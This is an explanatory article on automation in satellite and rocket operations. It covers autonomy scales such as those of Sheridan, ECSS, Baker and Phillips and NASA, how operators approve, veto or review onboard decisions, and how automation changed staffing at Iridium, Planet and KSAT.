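# Autonomy in space operations: operator workload and the human ability to intervene

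## How satellites and rockets are controlled, and what is handed to software

Space operations is the work of monitoring and commanding spacecraft and rockets after launch. This work may last twenty years for a satellite and a few minutes for a rocket. People do it by radio, on machines they cannot see or touch. Software has long done part of the work, and its share is growing.

Automation is software or hardware carrying out a task that a person would otherwise do. An operator is a person who monitors and commands spacecraft from the ground, not the company or agency that owns the satellite. Authority is the right to act without prior approval, and engineers can give it to a machine for one function while withholding it for another. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, cite narrower definitions from NASA, the US space agency, in which automation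 runs a pre-planned set of instructions and autonomy is a system's capacity to achieve goals independently of external control. The two are hard to separate in practice, and Baker and Phillips (2025), in *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels*, treat the distinction as a sliding scale. They add that many autonomous functions do not need artificial intelligence. Most of the software in this field uses no machine learning and follows fixed rules, such as turning the spacecraft towards the Sun if its power drops below a set level.

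When something fails and nobody can fix it in time, a spacecraft may have to enter safe mode, a minimal state meant to preserve power, temperature and contact until controllers on the ground can help. Typically, its instruments shut down and its solar panels turn to face the Sun. A rocket in flight has no equivalent state, so its flight may have to be terminated to protect people on the ground, usually by destroying the rocket or cutting its thrust. Either a person sending a radio command or an onboard computer triggers the flight termination system.

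### A command and an alarm

EUMETSAT (2023), the European weather-satellite agency, describes a command that tells a satellite in low orbit when sunlight will reach its sensors. The satellite needs this command from time to time because the hour shifts over the year. Even a routine command like this takes several steps. As NASA describes the process for small satellites, the mission operations team writes a plan and simulates the satellite's response. If the simulation leaves room for doubt, the team runs the commands on an engineering model, a working copy of the spacecraft hardware, before approving them. Control software then translates the approved command into code and routes it to a ground station, which transmits it when the satellite comes within range.

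A spacecraft sends measurements and status reports, called telemetry, to the ground. The control centre converts the raw digits into physical values, such as the temperature of a battery. Software like that used by DLR, the German Aerospace Center, then checks the values against limits, which nobody could do by eye. In *ESA Mission Operations*, a talk on the work of the European Space Agency (ESA), Hübner (2014) gave about 5,000 commands and 30,000 telemetry parameters as a measure of how complex a satellite is.

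A value outside its limits raises an alarm, and a person responds. ESA divides the work between spacecraft controllers, whom it calls the "drivers", and the engineers who write their procedures. In a 2026 Leonardo job advertisement, *Astrophysics Missions Spacecraft Controller*, the duties include answering alarms with "predefined recovery actions", keeping the log, handing over to the next shift and working with on-call engineers on anomalies. Where a mission needs constant cover, the shifts include nights, weekends and holidays.

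Much of a controller's work already follows written rules before any computer takes it over, but diagnosis is harder to write down. According to DLR's *Mission Control System*, operators have to work out the state of a distant spacecraft from abstract data and graphs, and very often only a specialist can tell what is happening on board.

Around midday on 22 September 2021, one of the three active reaction wheels on ESA's gamma-ray observatory Integral switched off without warning, probably after a charged particle struck the electronics. Reaction wheels turn a spacecraft by speeding up or slowing down. The wheel's momentum passed into the spacecraft, which began to rotate. Safe mode triggered but did not help, because it relied on thrusters that had failed the year before. According to ESA's *Three hours to save Integral* (2021), the spacecraft was soon turning about once every 21 minutes.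 The solar panels caught the Sun only briefly on each turn, and telemetry arrived in fragments.

The batteries were initially expected to last three hours. Operators extended this to more than six by switching off instruments and other non-critical equipment step by step. Meanwhile, the control team and industry experts analysed the state of the wheels and worked out a series of commands to slow the spacecraft's rotation by changing the wheel speeds. They sent the commands in the late afternoon. The commands took effect at once, but the spacecraft remained in immediate danger for another three hours.

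### Gaps in contact, and the size of the fleet

Integral's operators had a patchy radio link throughout. Operators of many other satellites would have had none. A geostationary satellite keeps its place above the equator, so a ground antenna can reach it at any time, but a satellite in low orbit comes into range only as it passes over. EUMETSAT has two passes a day for each of its two Sentinel-3 satellites. For Sentinel-6, it receives telemetry on all 14 to 15 daily passes but normally sends commands on only two. Suder described STF-1, a small research satellite, at a conference on small satellites. It comes into view of its antenna in Virginia four to six times a day, for about ten minutes each time. That makes 40 to 60 minutes of possible contact, or 3 to 4 per cent of the day, and the antenna serves several missions and works mainly on weekdays.

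Two passes a day leave an average gap of twelve hours, much longer than Integral's three hours. A satellite that turned away from the Sun just after a pass could drain its battery before anyone knew. Relay satellites can close the gaps, but they transmit data more slowly. According to NASA, current relays in low orbit carry 9.6 kilobits per second or less, while a small satellite can send 3 megabits per second or more straight to a ground station. The slower link might carry an alarm or a short command, but hardly a day's images.

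The number of satellites also changes the work. ESA flies about two dozen from its centre in Darmstadt, according to its page *What we do*. A large scientific spacecraft justifies engineers who know every part of it, but even these missions can share controllers. ESA's *Integral operations* (2006, updated for years afterwards) describes one controller looking after Integral and two other observatories in parallel.

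When a fleet has thousands of small, nearly identical satellites, nobody can follow each one. Operators watch the fleet as a whole and look at a single satellite when software flags it. Losing one satellite matters less than it would to ESA, but an error in the shared software matters more because every satellite may carry it. Much of the ground work also has to run without people. According to NASA, one commercial network of small antennas handled more than 1.5 million passes in 2023, or over 4,000 a day. For the small satellite TechEdSat-13, Gannon and colleagues (2023) automated data reception so that a pass needed no further human action once someone had scheduled it.

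### The launch range

A launch range is the area over which rockets fly from a launch site, together with the equipment that tracks them and protects the public. Its safety staff serve the people under the flight path, whose interests can conflict with the mission's. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in *Hazard Control Strategies Determination* (2022), the traditional way to protect the public from expendable rockets is flight abort, which means bringing a dangerous flight to a controlled end. The agency's *Flight Abort Hazard Control Strategy* (2024) says this is because such rockets fail more often than certified aircraft and one failure could do great harm.

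In the traditional arrangement, radar measurements, satellite-navigation data and telemetry go to a central computer. A display shows a map marked with destruct lines and the point where the rocket would come down if its thrust stopped at that moment. A flight safety officer, whom the FAA calls the Mission Flight Control Officer, watches the display. If the impact point crosses a line, the officer sends a radio command, and a receiver on the rocket sets off the devices that end the flight.

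The flight safety officer has little to deliberate about, because analysts set the limits before launch. They must allow for the delay between a broken rule and the equipment acting, and they must plan for lost tracking data. If the data fail while the rocket could still reach a limit, a countdown starts, and the flight has to end when it reaches zero, even if the rocket is flying perfectly. An ascent to low orbit takes roughly ten minutes, and a rocket that veers off course may leave only seconds for a decision, so the officer has no time to telephone an expert, as Integral's controllers could.

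### Three reasons for automating

Operators face pressure to hand decisions to software when they have too many vehicles to manage, too little time to respond, or no contact with the vehicle. Discussions of autonomy often fail to distinguish these situations, although each leaves people with a different job.

Hobbs and colleagues argue that the growing number of space objects makes it infeasible to recruit and train operators at the old ratio of one control room per spacecraft. In this case a person could still make any single decision well, but operators do not have enough attention to make them all. They therefore become supervisors who set policy for the fleet and deal with exceptions. They can take back control of one satellite or of ten, but not of the whole fleet at once, which a fault in the common software might require.

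During an ascent, a landing on another planet or a brief fly-by, people may see events clearly but have too little time to act on them. They have to exercise their judgement earlier, when they write and test the rules and decide whether to launch. A stop button adds little if the event is over before anyone can press it.

A spacecraft that is out of contact, whether behind a planet or between two passes, can often wait for help if it can keep itself powered and warm. Safe mode makes most sense in this case, with people planning beforehand and diagnosing afterwards, but the spacecraft must be able to enter it without help. In February 2026 an anomaly on the Coronagraph, one of the two spacecraft of ESA's Proba-3 mission, made it gradually lose its orientation and prevented it from entering safe mode as expected, according to ESA's *Work ongoing to restore contact with Proba-3's Coronagraph*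 (2026). Its solar panel no longer faced the Sun, and the ground lost contact. ESA's *Proba-3's Coronagraph is alive!* (2026) reported that a station in Spain picked up telemetry again after more than a month of silence, and that the spacecraft was by then stable in safe mode.

Several reasons for handing control to software can apply at once. A satellite in a large constellation may have to avoid a piece of debris within hours, between two passes over a ground station, while its operators are busy with other satellites. It is still useful to distinguish the reasons, because the remedies differ. Hiring more operators helps only when operators are overloaded, and more antennas or relay satellites help when the spacecraft is out of contact. Neither helps when events happen too fast for a person to react, as in a rocket launch.

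### Approval, veto and review

Suppose software on a satellite plans a manoeuvre to avoid debris. If the operator has to approve the manoeuvre, the satellite stays on its course until someone does. If the operator has a veto, the software announces the manoeuvre and carries it out unless someone stops it in time. Under review, the satellite moves first and the operator reads about it later. The operator can then change the rule for future manoeuvres but cannot stop this one.

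One spacecraft can combine these arrangements. Baker and Phillips propose one of several numbered scales of autonomy. At a middle level of their scale, software handles faults on its own but submits its mission plans to the ground for approval. At higher levels, it carries out those plans and reports the results, and people check on it at regular intervals or, at the top level, occasionally. The scale has no separate level for the veto. The closest equivalent is the "possible override" that Baker and Phillips find in other industries' scales.

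Operators can veto a manoeuvre only if the notice reaches the ground, someone reads and understands it, and a command goes up before the manoeuvre begins. If a satellite has two command passes a day, they usually cannot veto something due in the next hour and can only review it afterwards. Requiring approval has a different weakness because an overloaded operator may go on approving every request without judging any of them. Hobbs and colleagues note in their survey of research on trust that operators with a very high workload are likely to rely on an automated aid even when they do not trust it.

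### What routine work does for the operator

All three arrangements assume that the person will understand the situation and still be able to do the work when needed. Automation can make both harder. It tends to take over routine tasks first, because they are the easiest to write down as rules, but those tasks also keep operators informed and practised. Going through the telemetry on every pass maintains situation awareness, which means knowing what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next, and sending commands every day helps operators remember how to do it. Without this routine work, they deal with the spacecraft mainly when something has gone wrong in a way that the rules do not cover.

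Rehearsal can replace some of the lost practice. NASA describes pre-launch rehearsals in which the whole team takes its stations and works through simulated telemetry with anomalies inserted. This does little for an operator who joins years after launch.

Integral's second recovery suggests that recent practice helps operators, though it is only one case. A few hours after the first rescue, the spacecraft began to spin again, and this time the team recovered it in a couple of hours. ESA credits the lessons of the day before. But the team also had a sequence of commands that it knew would work, so practice does not fully explain why the second recovery was faster.

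ESA then began automating the rescue with software that would repeat many of the operators' steps much faster. The new safe mode uses the reaction wheels in place of the failed thrusters, and it had triggered in orbit for the first time by March 2023 (ESA, *Integral's new safe mode activates for the first time*, 2023). This surely made the spacecraft safer, but its operators would have less occasion to stop a spin by hand.

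## Scales of autonomy, and how a level is chosen for each function

An autonomy scale ranks arrangements such as approval, veto and review between two extremes, a person doing everything and a machine doing everything. Each step on the scale is an autonomy level. Engineers use several of these scales for spacecraft, and "level 3" may mean very different things on different scales.

### Ten levels and four stages

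The best-known scale comes from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank. *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy* (Proud, Hart and Mrozinski, 2003) reproduces a version of it from one of Sheridan's later books. At level 1 the computer gives no help. It lists every possible action at level 2, narrows the list to a few at level 3 and suggests a single action at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. From level 7 upwards the computer acts without waiting. It always reports to the person at level 7 and reports only on request at level 8, so at both levels the person can review what it did. At level 9 it reports only if its own program calls for a report, and at level 10 it ignores the person.

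Proud and colleagues, engineers at NASA's Johnson Space Center, noticed that the scale combines two questions. Levels 2 to 4 concern who makes a decision, while levels 5 to 9 concern how the decision is carried out. A system can be highly autonomous in one respect but not the other. A heater that switches on below a set temperature doesn't compare options, but it ranks at level 7 or above because it acts without asking for approval. Software that plans a complex manoeuvre and then waits for approval ranks at level 5, although it does far more of the analysis.

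*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides any task into four stages, each with its own degree of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. In a control centre, software may collect and check all the telemetry, which is a high degree of automation at the first stage, while a person still chooses and sends every command. The model is meant to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far, because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Designers who use it first consider how a proposed level would affect the operator's workload, situation awareness, vigilance and skill, and then how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action could do.

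### Two scales for spacecraft

The European reference is *Space segment operability* (ECSS-E-ST-70-11C Rev.1, 2025), a standard for uncrewed spacecraft. It comes from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), through which ESA, national agencies and industry associations agree on common rules. The standard defines on-board autonomy as the ability to manage normal operations or emergencies without help from the ground "for a given period of time", so whether a spacecraft counts as autonomous depends on how long it must operate alone.

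The standard has four levels for carrying out a mission. At E1, the ground controls the spacecraft in real time, and the spacecraft stores a few commands for safety. At E2, the spacecraft follows a schedule that the ground loaded in advance, usually as commands with a time attached. At E3, it can also respond to events by running stored procedures, and at E4 it can revise its own plan to meet a goal. Two separate levels cover data. A D1 spacecraft stores essential data, such as reports of events, during a ground outage or a failure. A D2 spacecraft stores all its data, so it need not lose any observations if a pass is missed. An Earth-observation satellite that follows a fixed schedule and keeps its images until the next pass would be E2 and D2.

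The E levels cover only normal operations. ECSS has separate fault-management rules for failures, and it requires that the ground be able to switch each autonomous function on and off. It leaves the choice of level to the mission, which has to consider how long an interruption it can accept, how much ground-station coverage to expect and how long the ground might unexpectedly be unavailable. The choice also depends on cost, since making a spacecraft easier to operate can raise development costs but lowers operating costs.

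Baker and Phillips propose six levels, which resemble the scales for cars and aircraft. A level 0 spacecraft can put itself into safe mode, but ground control analyses every situation and determines every other action. At level 1 the spacecraft also sends ground control its own assessment of its condition and surroundings, which operators can check against other telemetry. At level 2 it forecasts risks and proposes remedies, but operators must start any action. At level 3 it has authority to deal with faults and risks, at level 4 it also has authority to carry out its mission plans, and at level 5 it also sets its own mission parameters.

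| ECSS level | What the spacecraft does | Nearest level in Baker and Phillips | Where the two differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Obeys the ground in real time | 0 | Level 0 includes automatic safe mode, which ECSS covers under fault management |
| E2 | Follows a schedule from the ground | 0 | Baker and Phillips have no separate step for stored schedules |
| E3 | Responds to events with stored procedures | Partly 3 | Level 3 gives freedom to act on faults and risks, E3 on events in normal operations |
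| E4 | Revises its plan to meet a goal | 3 or 4 | The answer depends on whether the ground must approve the plan, which the E levels leave open |
| None | Assesses itself and proposes remedies | 1 and 2 | The E levels grade execution and leave out advice |
| None | Sets its own mission parameters | 5 | E4 covers planning towards a goal, not choosing one |

The scales differ because the ECSS levels mainly describe the form of the ground's instructions, whereas Baker and Phillips's levels depend on who analyses, plans and approves. Moving from E1 to E2 greatly changes an operator's work, because a satellite with a stored schedule can operate between passes and one under real-time control cannot. Both satellites are at level 0 on Baker and Phillips's scale, because the ground has determined every action.

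*Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) applies the same six levels to a constellation as a whole. It rejects an earlier scale for drones that puts single vehicles on the lower levels and groups on the upper ones, because that scale implies that each member must be highly autonomous before it can join a group. This would exclude simple satellites that still do something useful. In the paper's scheme, a constellation's level does not depend on whether one satellite directs the others or each decides for itself. The difference could matter a good deal to an operator who wants to stop the satellites, because a group without a central decision-maker has no single place to send the command.

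Baker and Phillips add a separate scale for the ground, which depends on whether a person or software reads the telemetry and chooses the commands. A third scale is for military commanders who use many spacecraft and ground stations. The ground scale is needed because a constellation could be at level 0 in space and level 4 on the ground, with satellites that only carry out commands and no person approving those commands. Baker and Phillips prefer autonomy on board to autonomy only on the ground, because contact with spacecraft is limited. But they suggest that the ground may be the better place to start, since engineers can test and correct software there much faster.

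### What a single number hides

A single autonomy level for a whole spacecraft can obscure which decisions people make and which the spacecraft makes. Even at level 0, where people control everything else, a spacecraft enters safe mode on its own. At level 3, it can respond to a fault without approval but needs approval for a new observing plan. Someone who knows only the level cannot tell which decisions an operator could still stop. Proud and colleagues conclude that it is not useful to call a system autonomous or not autonomous, and that a proper description lists a level for each function.

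Baker and Phillips do not really dispute this. They concede that their definitions contain loose terms and give designers little help. They offer the levels for education and for communication with lawmakers, officials and the public, and expect the levels to appear in marketing material. A short scale suits these uses better than a table with dozens of entries, and a lawmaker who knows the automation levels for cars will recognise the pattern.

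The resemblance to the car scale can also mislead. Hobbs and colleagues describe a level 3 car as one that drives itself in limited conditions but may ask the person to take over. The driver has to be ready for an emergency, while the operator of a level 3 spacecraft mostly judges proposals and may hear of the emergency afterwards. This difference would matter more in law than in marketing, and Baker and Phillips raise the question of whether governments should regulate minimum requirements and certification.

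Assigning each function its own level answers the objection about hidden decisions, but it does not necessarily predict how operators will behave. In an exchange with the researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models built on stages of human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems. They write of a "frustrating discrepancy" between the models' predictions and real-life observations. The stages are useful for recording who does what, but less useful for predicting how well the arrangement will work.

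### NASA's function-by-function method

Proud and colleagues needed to choose a level of autonomy for SMART, a prototype flight manager they were still developing for a future crewed vehicle, with NASA's planned Orbital Space Plane as the test case. The literature they found dealt with tests of finished systems and assumed that complete autonomy was the goal. NASA's past practice also gave them little guidance. During Apollo, NASA left most decisions to controllers on the ground because computers were slow and the deadline was close, and it kept that arrangement for the Space Shuttle largely to save money.

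The team first divided the flight manager into functions and labelled each one "observe", "orient", "decide" or "act", terms from military strategist John Boyd's model of decision-making. These correspond closely to the four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues. Each label has its own eight-level scale. At levels 1 and 2 the person does the main work, at levels 3 to 5 the computer works with the person, and at levels 6 to 8 the computer works independently while the person has less and less information and power to override. A level 5 "observe" function filters data for the operator, whereas a level 5 "act" function gives the operator limited time to veto an action. The same level on two scales therefore does not imply the same cost or training.

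Designers, programmers and operators then answer a questionnaire about each function, mostly on five-point scales. The published version, which covers "decide" functions, has 35 questions. Some are scored in the opposite direction from others, so that respondents cannot easily manipulate the result. The first version combined all the answers into one number, but the team found that this mixed up how far people would trust the automation with whether it was worth building, so the later version produces two limits.

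The trust limit depends on factors such as how likely an unforeseen situation is, whether a person can understand the function well enough to know when to override it, and whether the same inputs always give the same output. Suppose an engine is about to shut down and the computer ranks Morón above Zaragoza as an emergency landing site in Spain. A person might know that Zaragoza is better, because the faulty engine will run for another twenty seconds and the secondary engines will then ignite. A function is hard to automate if operators regularly have to make such corrections in their heads. In another example, a program reduced the suitability of a landing site to a single number that users had to compare with 1. The users found this unfamiliar and did not trust it.

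The cost/benefit limit depends on how useful the automation would be, how critical the function is to the safety of the crew and vehicle, how much time there is to act, and how much work the software would take to write and test. The design level is then the lower of the two limits:

design level = min(trust limit, cost/benefit limit)

If a function has a trust limit of 4 and a cost/benefit limit of 6, the team can build it at level 4, or run tests and train users until trust rises. If the limits are reversed, people will accept more automation than is worth paying for, and the team has to cut the cost or find a greater benefit before going beyond level 4.

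In the trial on the Orbital Space Plane, ascent functions tended to receive higher levels of autonomy than functions for other phases of flight, and "decide" functions received the lowest. Shortage of time during ascent raises the cost/benefit limit, because a person may be too slow, but it also lowers the trust limit, because nobody on the ground has time to step in if the software meets a situation its designers did not foresee, so it does not always favor more autonomy. The low levels for "decide" functions partly reflect custom. Proud and colleagues attribute them to NASA's experience of leaving most decisions to people. One of the trust questions is also what level of autonomy the function has already reached in human spaceflight, so the method tends to repeat past practice.

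The numbers were also provisional because the team had not yet calibrated its formulas. A result of 5 did not reliably mean level 5 on the scale, so users could only compare one function with another. Answers varied with the respondent's background, so the team proposed averaging several people's results. The questionnaire did not yet cover how to divide work between the spacecraft and the ground. *Methodology for prototyping increased levels of automation for spacecraft rendezvous functions* discusses a later NASA tool, the Function-specific Level of Autonomy and Automation Tool, in connection with the Crew Exploration Vehicle, the planned successor to the Shuttle.

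### A low battery and an orbit change

An imagined satellite in low orbit has two command passes a day. It needs a response when its battery runs low, and it occasionally needs its orbit raised to offset atmospheric drag. The levels below are illustrative judgements on NASA's eight-level scales, not results from the questionnaire.

| Stage | Low battery | Orbit change |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | 6: software filters and prioritises the readings that people see | 5: software filters the readings but does not prioritise them |
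| Orient | 6: software interprets the readings, and people see all the results | 4: software makes predictions, and people interpret them |
| Decide | 6: software ranks the options and gives its reasons | 3: software and people both rank the options, and the people's ranking counts |
| Act | 6: software acts and reports, and people can override it afterwards | 3: software acts once a person has approved |

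The battery could drain between two passes, so only the onboard computer can watch the charge, and people will see the readings later. Interpreting the readings requires little more than comparing several in a row with a limit, so that one bad value does not trigger the response. Little is left to decide in flight because engineers chose safe mode as the response before launch. It is reasonable for the satellite to act without approval because a false alarm only interrupts some observations, while a missed alarm may lead to the loss of the satellite. Finding out why the battery ran low is a different function, and people should still do most of that analysis.

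For the orbit change, operators have days to prepare, but they cannot recover the fuel once it is burned. Software should still collect and filter the position measurements, which are too many to read by hand, but engineers have reason to look at them unranked, since a small oddity may be the first sign of a weak thruster. A computer should calculate the path and fuel use for each possible manoeuvre, but a person's ranking of the options should prevail, because the choice involves weighing fuel against observing time and the remaining life of the mission. The operator sends approval during a pass, and the satellite fires its thrusters at the set time, when it may be out of contact. Stopping a burn that goes wrong therefore has to be a separate function, with "act" at level 6 or above.

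The two limits help to explain the difference. Both are high for the battery rule because it is short and predictable and protects the whole satellite. Software that chose orbit changes without human help would hardly repay its cost on one satellite that manoeuvres once a month. On a thousand satellites it might, which would raise the cost/benefit limit, but the trust limit would not rise until someone had tested the software.

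### Readiness and trust

An autonomy level describes how people and software divide the work, but the software may not be good enough for its share. Hobbs and colleagues therefore developed the Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels, which rate maturity and trust on two separate nine-step scales. The US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, had set up the group that produced the levels in 2019.

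The readiness scale tracks four aspects of a system: how far tests have shown that it works correctly, how realistic its setting is, how complete the software is, and how well its developers have worked out its interaction with operators. At level 1 the system is an idea with no code. By level 5 prototypes run in real time on realistic inputs, and by level 9 the system has worked successfully in several missions. The published definitions still need work, because the software criterion at level 7 repeats level 3's wording about early prototypes, although level 6 already requires code that meets flight standards.

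A system's level on the trust scale depends on who finds its performance acceptable and understandable. At levels 1 and 2 this is the designer, and at levels 3 and 4 it is a tester. From level 5, the system has to satisfy an operator, first in simulation and then in more realistic settings. Level 8 adds conditions known to cause errors, and level 9 requires acceptance by the whole community of operators. Hobbs and colleagues expect that further research will have to refine these levels.

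Separate scales for trust and maturity show when users are over-confident in an immature system or under-confident in a mature one. NASA's earlier method doesn't make this distinction. A low trust limit keeps the level of automation down even if the distrust is unjustified, and a high limit allows more automation even if the trust is misplaced.

To illustrate the scales, Hobbs and colleagues imagine a satellite that docks with another under the control of a neural network trained by trial and reward in simulation. Early on, the developers represent the spacecraft as a single moving point. Later, they run the software on flight-like processors while operators monitor the reasons for its decisions and its safety limits. At level 7, a real satellite in orbit practises docking with a target simulated on a computer on the ground, so the two cannot collide. Two real satellites can also rehearse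 safely while 50 kilometres apart, using software that treats the distance as 1 kilometre.

Operators can also build trust in software during a mission by letting it choose actions without carrying them out. The team behind AEGIS, software that selects scientific targets for Mars rovers, let it run more and more of the planning steps before allowing it to make an observation. An "act" function can therefore start at a low level of autonomy and move to a higher one as evidence accumulates, if the task leaves people time to compare the software's choices with their own.

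### How companies make the choice

Commercial developers weigh some considerations that neither method includes. Smith, Mott and Williams, at the Colorado School of Mines, interviewed five space-robotics professionals. *Perspectives on Level of Autonomy Decisions in Space Robotics* (2024) reports the first results, and *Robot, Take the Joystick* gives a fuller account. The participants worked for five different companies, from startups to large firms, and had roughly 5 to 25 years of experience. Most had been engineers and now managed projects or companies, and one had been a spacecraft operator. The interviews, held online in November 2023, lasted between half an hour and an hour. One researcher labelled recurring ideas in the transcripts and grouped them into three themes.

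Some of the reasons were technical. One participant described a mission with a delay of an hour or more and operations that lasted only a few minutes, so the spacecraft had to carry them out alone. Where onboard computers were too weak to run complex decision-making software, people made those decisions instead. Several participants planned to start new robots under closer human control, and one expected to use data from a first mission to develop more autonomy for later ones.

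Other reasons had more to do with feelings about control. One company let people abort an operation to increase trust in the system, although the participant said an abort at the wrong time could make the situation more dangerous. Another participant had given astronauts a role in a task that did not need them so they would feel involved during a long mission. Some participants distrusted people more than software, and one did not want operators "grabbing the stick and going haywire". Operators may therefore be given the power to intervene mainly to reassure someone, and having that power does not prove that using it would help.

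Participants disagreed about whether autonomy is worth its cost. One said that with autonomy "you're spending $100 to save a nickel" and called humans "the cheapest computers that we have". Another, who worked on robots that service satellites, expected the early expense to pay off heavily and pointed to the cost of training staff for rare events. The two views are easier to reconcile if the number of spacecraft is considered, since several participants thought autonomy was poor value on a one-off spacecraft but worthwhile across many.

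Smith and colleagues recommend that people remain supervisors but intervene directly only when needed, and they suggest that software should also check human decisions made under pressure. Their participants saw little room for direct human control, at least on large fleets. One said that without automation "you'd have thousands of people coordinating with each other". Five interviews can show that such motives exist, but not how common they are, and Smith and colleagues want to hear from more operators.

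## How many satellites one operator can look after

A control room needs a minimum number of people however quiet it is. *Impact of Launch Cadence on the Automation & Economics of Constellation Operations* (Pizzuto and Ziegler, 2024), a study from DLR, uses the rule of thumb that keeping one seat occupied 24 hours a day, seven days a week, takes at least 5.4 full-time staff. Two seats take about eleven people, whether the fleet has one satellite or several hundred. A satellite owner can therefore raise the number of satellites per operator by launching more satellites, so the ratio is a poor measure of automation unless one also knows what the operators do.

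### What fills the day

Someone has to plan the contacts by deciding which antenna will serve which satellite on each pass, and check the satellite's health during the pass or soon after it. Orbit upkeep involves measuring and predicting the orbit and correcting it with thrusters. New satellites need commissioning, which is a series of checks and calibrations between separation from the rocket and regular service. Old satellites have to leave their orbits, and anomalies interrupt all of these tasks.

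Iridium's *A Day in the Life of an Iridium SNOC Engineer* describes a nine o'clock meeting held while the company, which runs a satellite telephone network, was replacing its fleet. People from every team attended, and little of what they discussed was routine monitoring. They covered a satellite about to finish a long drift to its new orbital plane, software loads, service activations and preparations for lowering several satellites.

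Satellite owners generally automated repetitive calculations and checks first. In June 2005 NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center invited several of them to compare methods. *Best Practices for Operations of Satellite Constellations* (Howard, Oza and Smith) reports the results without naming the companies. One constellation involved 15,000 activities a week. Software handled most routine activities, and people mainly dealt with the exceptions, which were common in a large fleet. Most teams still executed manoeuvres and controlled ground antennas by hand. Howard and colleagues found it more efficient to remove a task than to speed it up. For example, if a satellite carries a GPS receiver, people on the ground rarely need to work out its orbit.

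Some owners have since automated manoeuvres too. Planet, an American company that photographs all of the Earth's land every day, has about 20 satellites with thrusters. *A Continuous Low-Thrust Maneuver Automation System for Electric Propulsion LEO Satellite Operations* (Mascolo, Thawer and Paul, 2025) describes the ground software that plans their burns. One program checks each planned burn against safety and feasibility conditions and releases it if it passes. Afterwards, another program classifies the result as a full burn, a partial burn or no burn, and starts a new orbit calculation. The newest satellites have electric thrusters, which push weakly and need frequent burns lasting tens of minutes. A person can easily approve one satellite's monthly orbit change, but approving every one of these burns would take up much more of the day.

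### Alerts in place of constant watching

*Too many satellites to operate?* (Flores Pozo and Fukuzato, 2018) describes the traditional arrangement, in which a dedicated controller watched every contact and engineers stayed on call. *From 1 to 10 million yearly satellite connections* (Wegener, 2025) reports that network operators at KSAT, a Norwegian ground-station company, until recently checked each contact largely by hand. KSAT now handles more than three million contacts a year. If each lasts ten minutes, about 57 are in progress at once, on average. The company is moving to automatic alarms and incident tickets, and its staff's work is shifting from monitoring to solving problems.

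McGill (2022), in *How to Effectively Operate 100's of Satellites*, describes a similar change at Planet. Operators used to work in pairs, day and night, reading the logs and telemetry from every contact with the company's high-resolution SkySat satellites. Planet then added software that compares the telemetry with limits during the contact and searches the satellite's event records for signs of a fault. Its responses follow fixed rules. If there is one known anomaly and more than two minutes of the contact remain, it runs a stored response, such as switching a unit off and on again, and checks whether it worked. If the response fails, the software can command safe mode. If there are several anomalies at once, it commands safe mode immediately. It also alerts the operators.

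Planet could then end the SkySat night shifts and move those operators to a normal working day. For its smaller Dove satellites, daily monitoring fell from about four hours to about 30 minutes. Operators on the Dove team took week-long turns on call, checked in for about an hour each day, and spent much of the remaining time developing software. A week on call for the SkySats took three full days, although Planet had only 21 SkySats and about 200 Doves, so the number of satellites was evidently a poor guide to the workload. The teams could not predict when anomalies would occur, so they left spare time in their development plans.

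An alert helps only if someone has foreseen the condition that should trigger it, so Planet's operators also review figures for the whole fleet to find satellites that behave differently from the rest. This takes far less time than reading every log, but it leaves operators less familiar with each satellite.

Whether an owner can do without a night shift depends largely on the service it sells. All the constellations that Howard and colleagues describe had at least a few people on duty around the clock, because an interruption cost revenue and could affect emergency communications. *The future of satellite constellations*, satsearch's interview with the control-software supplier Terma, illustrates office-hours cover with a fault at five on a Saturday morning that nobody fixes until Monday. An owner of imaging satellites might accept some missing pictures, but a telephone company could hardly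 leave its customers without service for a weekend.

### Staffing at Iridium and Planet

Iridium began launching its production satellites in 1997. Drawing on a 2006 paper by Ivanov and colleagues, Pizzuto and Ziegler estimate that the company then had 26 mission planners and 17 orbit analysts, or 43 people. They inferred these numbers from the shift pattern, not from a published headcount. Over six years the company introduced more than 600 scripts, a master program to coordinate them, and automatic monitoring that notified staff remotely. It merged the two teams and cut their hours from round-the-clock cover to the normal working day. Effort on routine planning and orbit work fell by 90 per cent.

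The 90 per cent reduction applies only to routine tasks, and the 43 people do not include everyone needed to run the network. If their whole workload had fallen by 90 per cent, about four people could have done the remaining work. With 66 satellites, the ratio would have risen from about 1.5 to 15 satellites per person.

Pizzuto and Ziegler, citing a 2018 paper by Longanbach and McGill, report that the number of operators per SkySat fell from 8 in 2013 to 0.8 in 2018. Planet bought the SkySats only in 2017, so part of this reduction happened under another company. Much of it came from launching more satellites. There was one SkySat in orbit at the end of 2013, which meant eight operators in total, and there were 13 by the end of 2017, which at 0.8 operators each implies about ten. The team seems to have grown slightly while the fleet became thirteen times larger.

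Manual work across the whole SkySat fleet fell from 16 person-hours a day to 3, even as the fleet grew. This is better evidence of automation than the number of satellites per operator. That ratio implies a team of about ten, although three hours of routine work would not fill one person's day. Shift cover, new launches, anomalies and software development might explain the difference.

Planet's Dove figures measure the speed of commissioning. A new Dove may be spinning at up to 40 degrees per second when the ground first makes contact. The satellite first runs its magnetic coils for a few minutes to test whether they slow the spin or speed it up. Once it is stable, it opens its solar panels. The ground then checks the fast radio and calibrates the sensors in two manoeuvres before the satellite takes its first picture. *Automated fleet commissioning workflows at Planet* (Gutierrez Ahumada,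 Doerksen and Zeller) describes how a program at the ground station now manages the steps up to panel deployment. On each pass, the program uses telemetry to check that the last step worked and schedules the next one. Early Doves ran the sequence on board, but operators found it hard to follow and correct, so Planet moved it to the ground.

The 20 satellites launched in April 2019 took an average of 38 days and 23 hours each to go from first contact to first picture. The 48 launched in January 2021 took an average of 4 days and 6 hours each, and the whole campaign for the 40 of these that the rocket released directly took 13 days. The average number of contacts needed to calibrate a satellite fell from about 180 to about 20. This mattered because antennas were the main bottleneck. Another program reassigned passes every few minutes to the satellites that needed them most.

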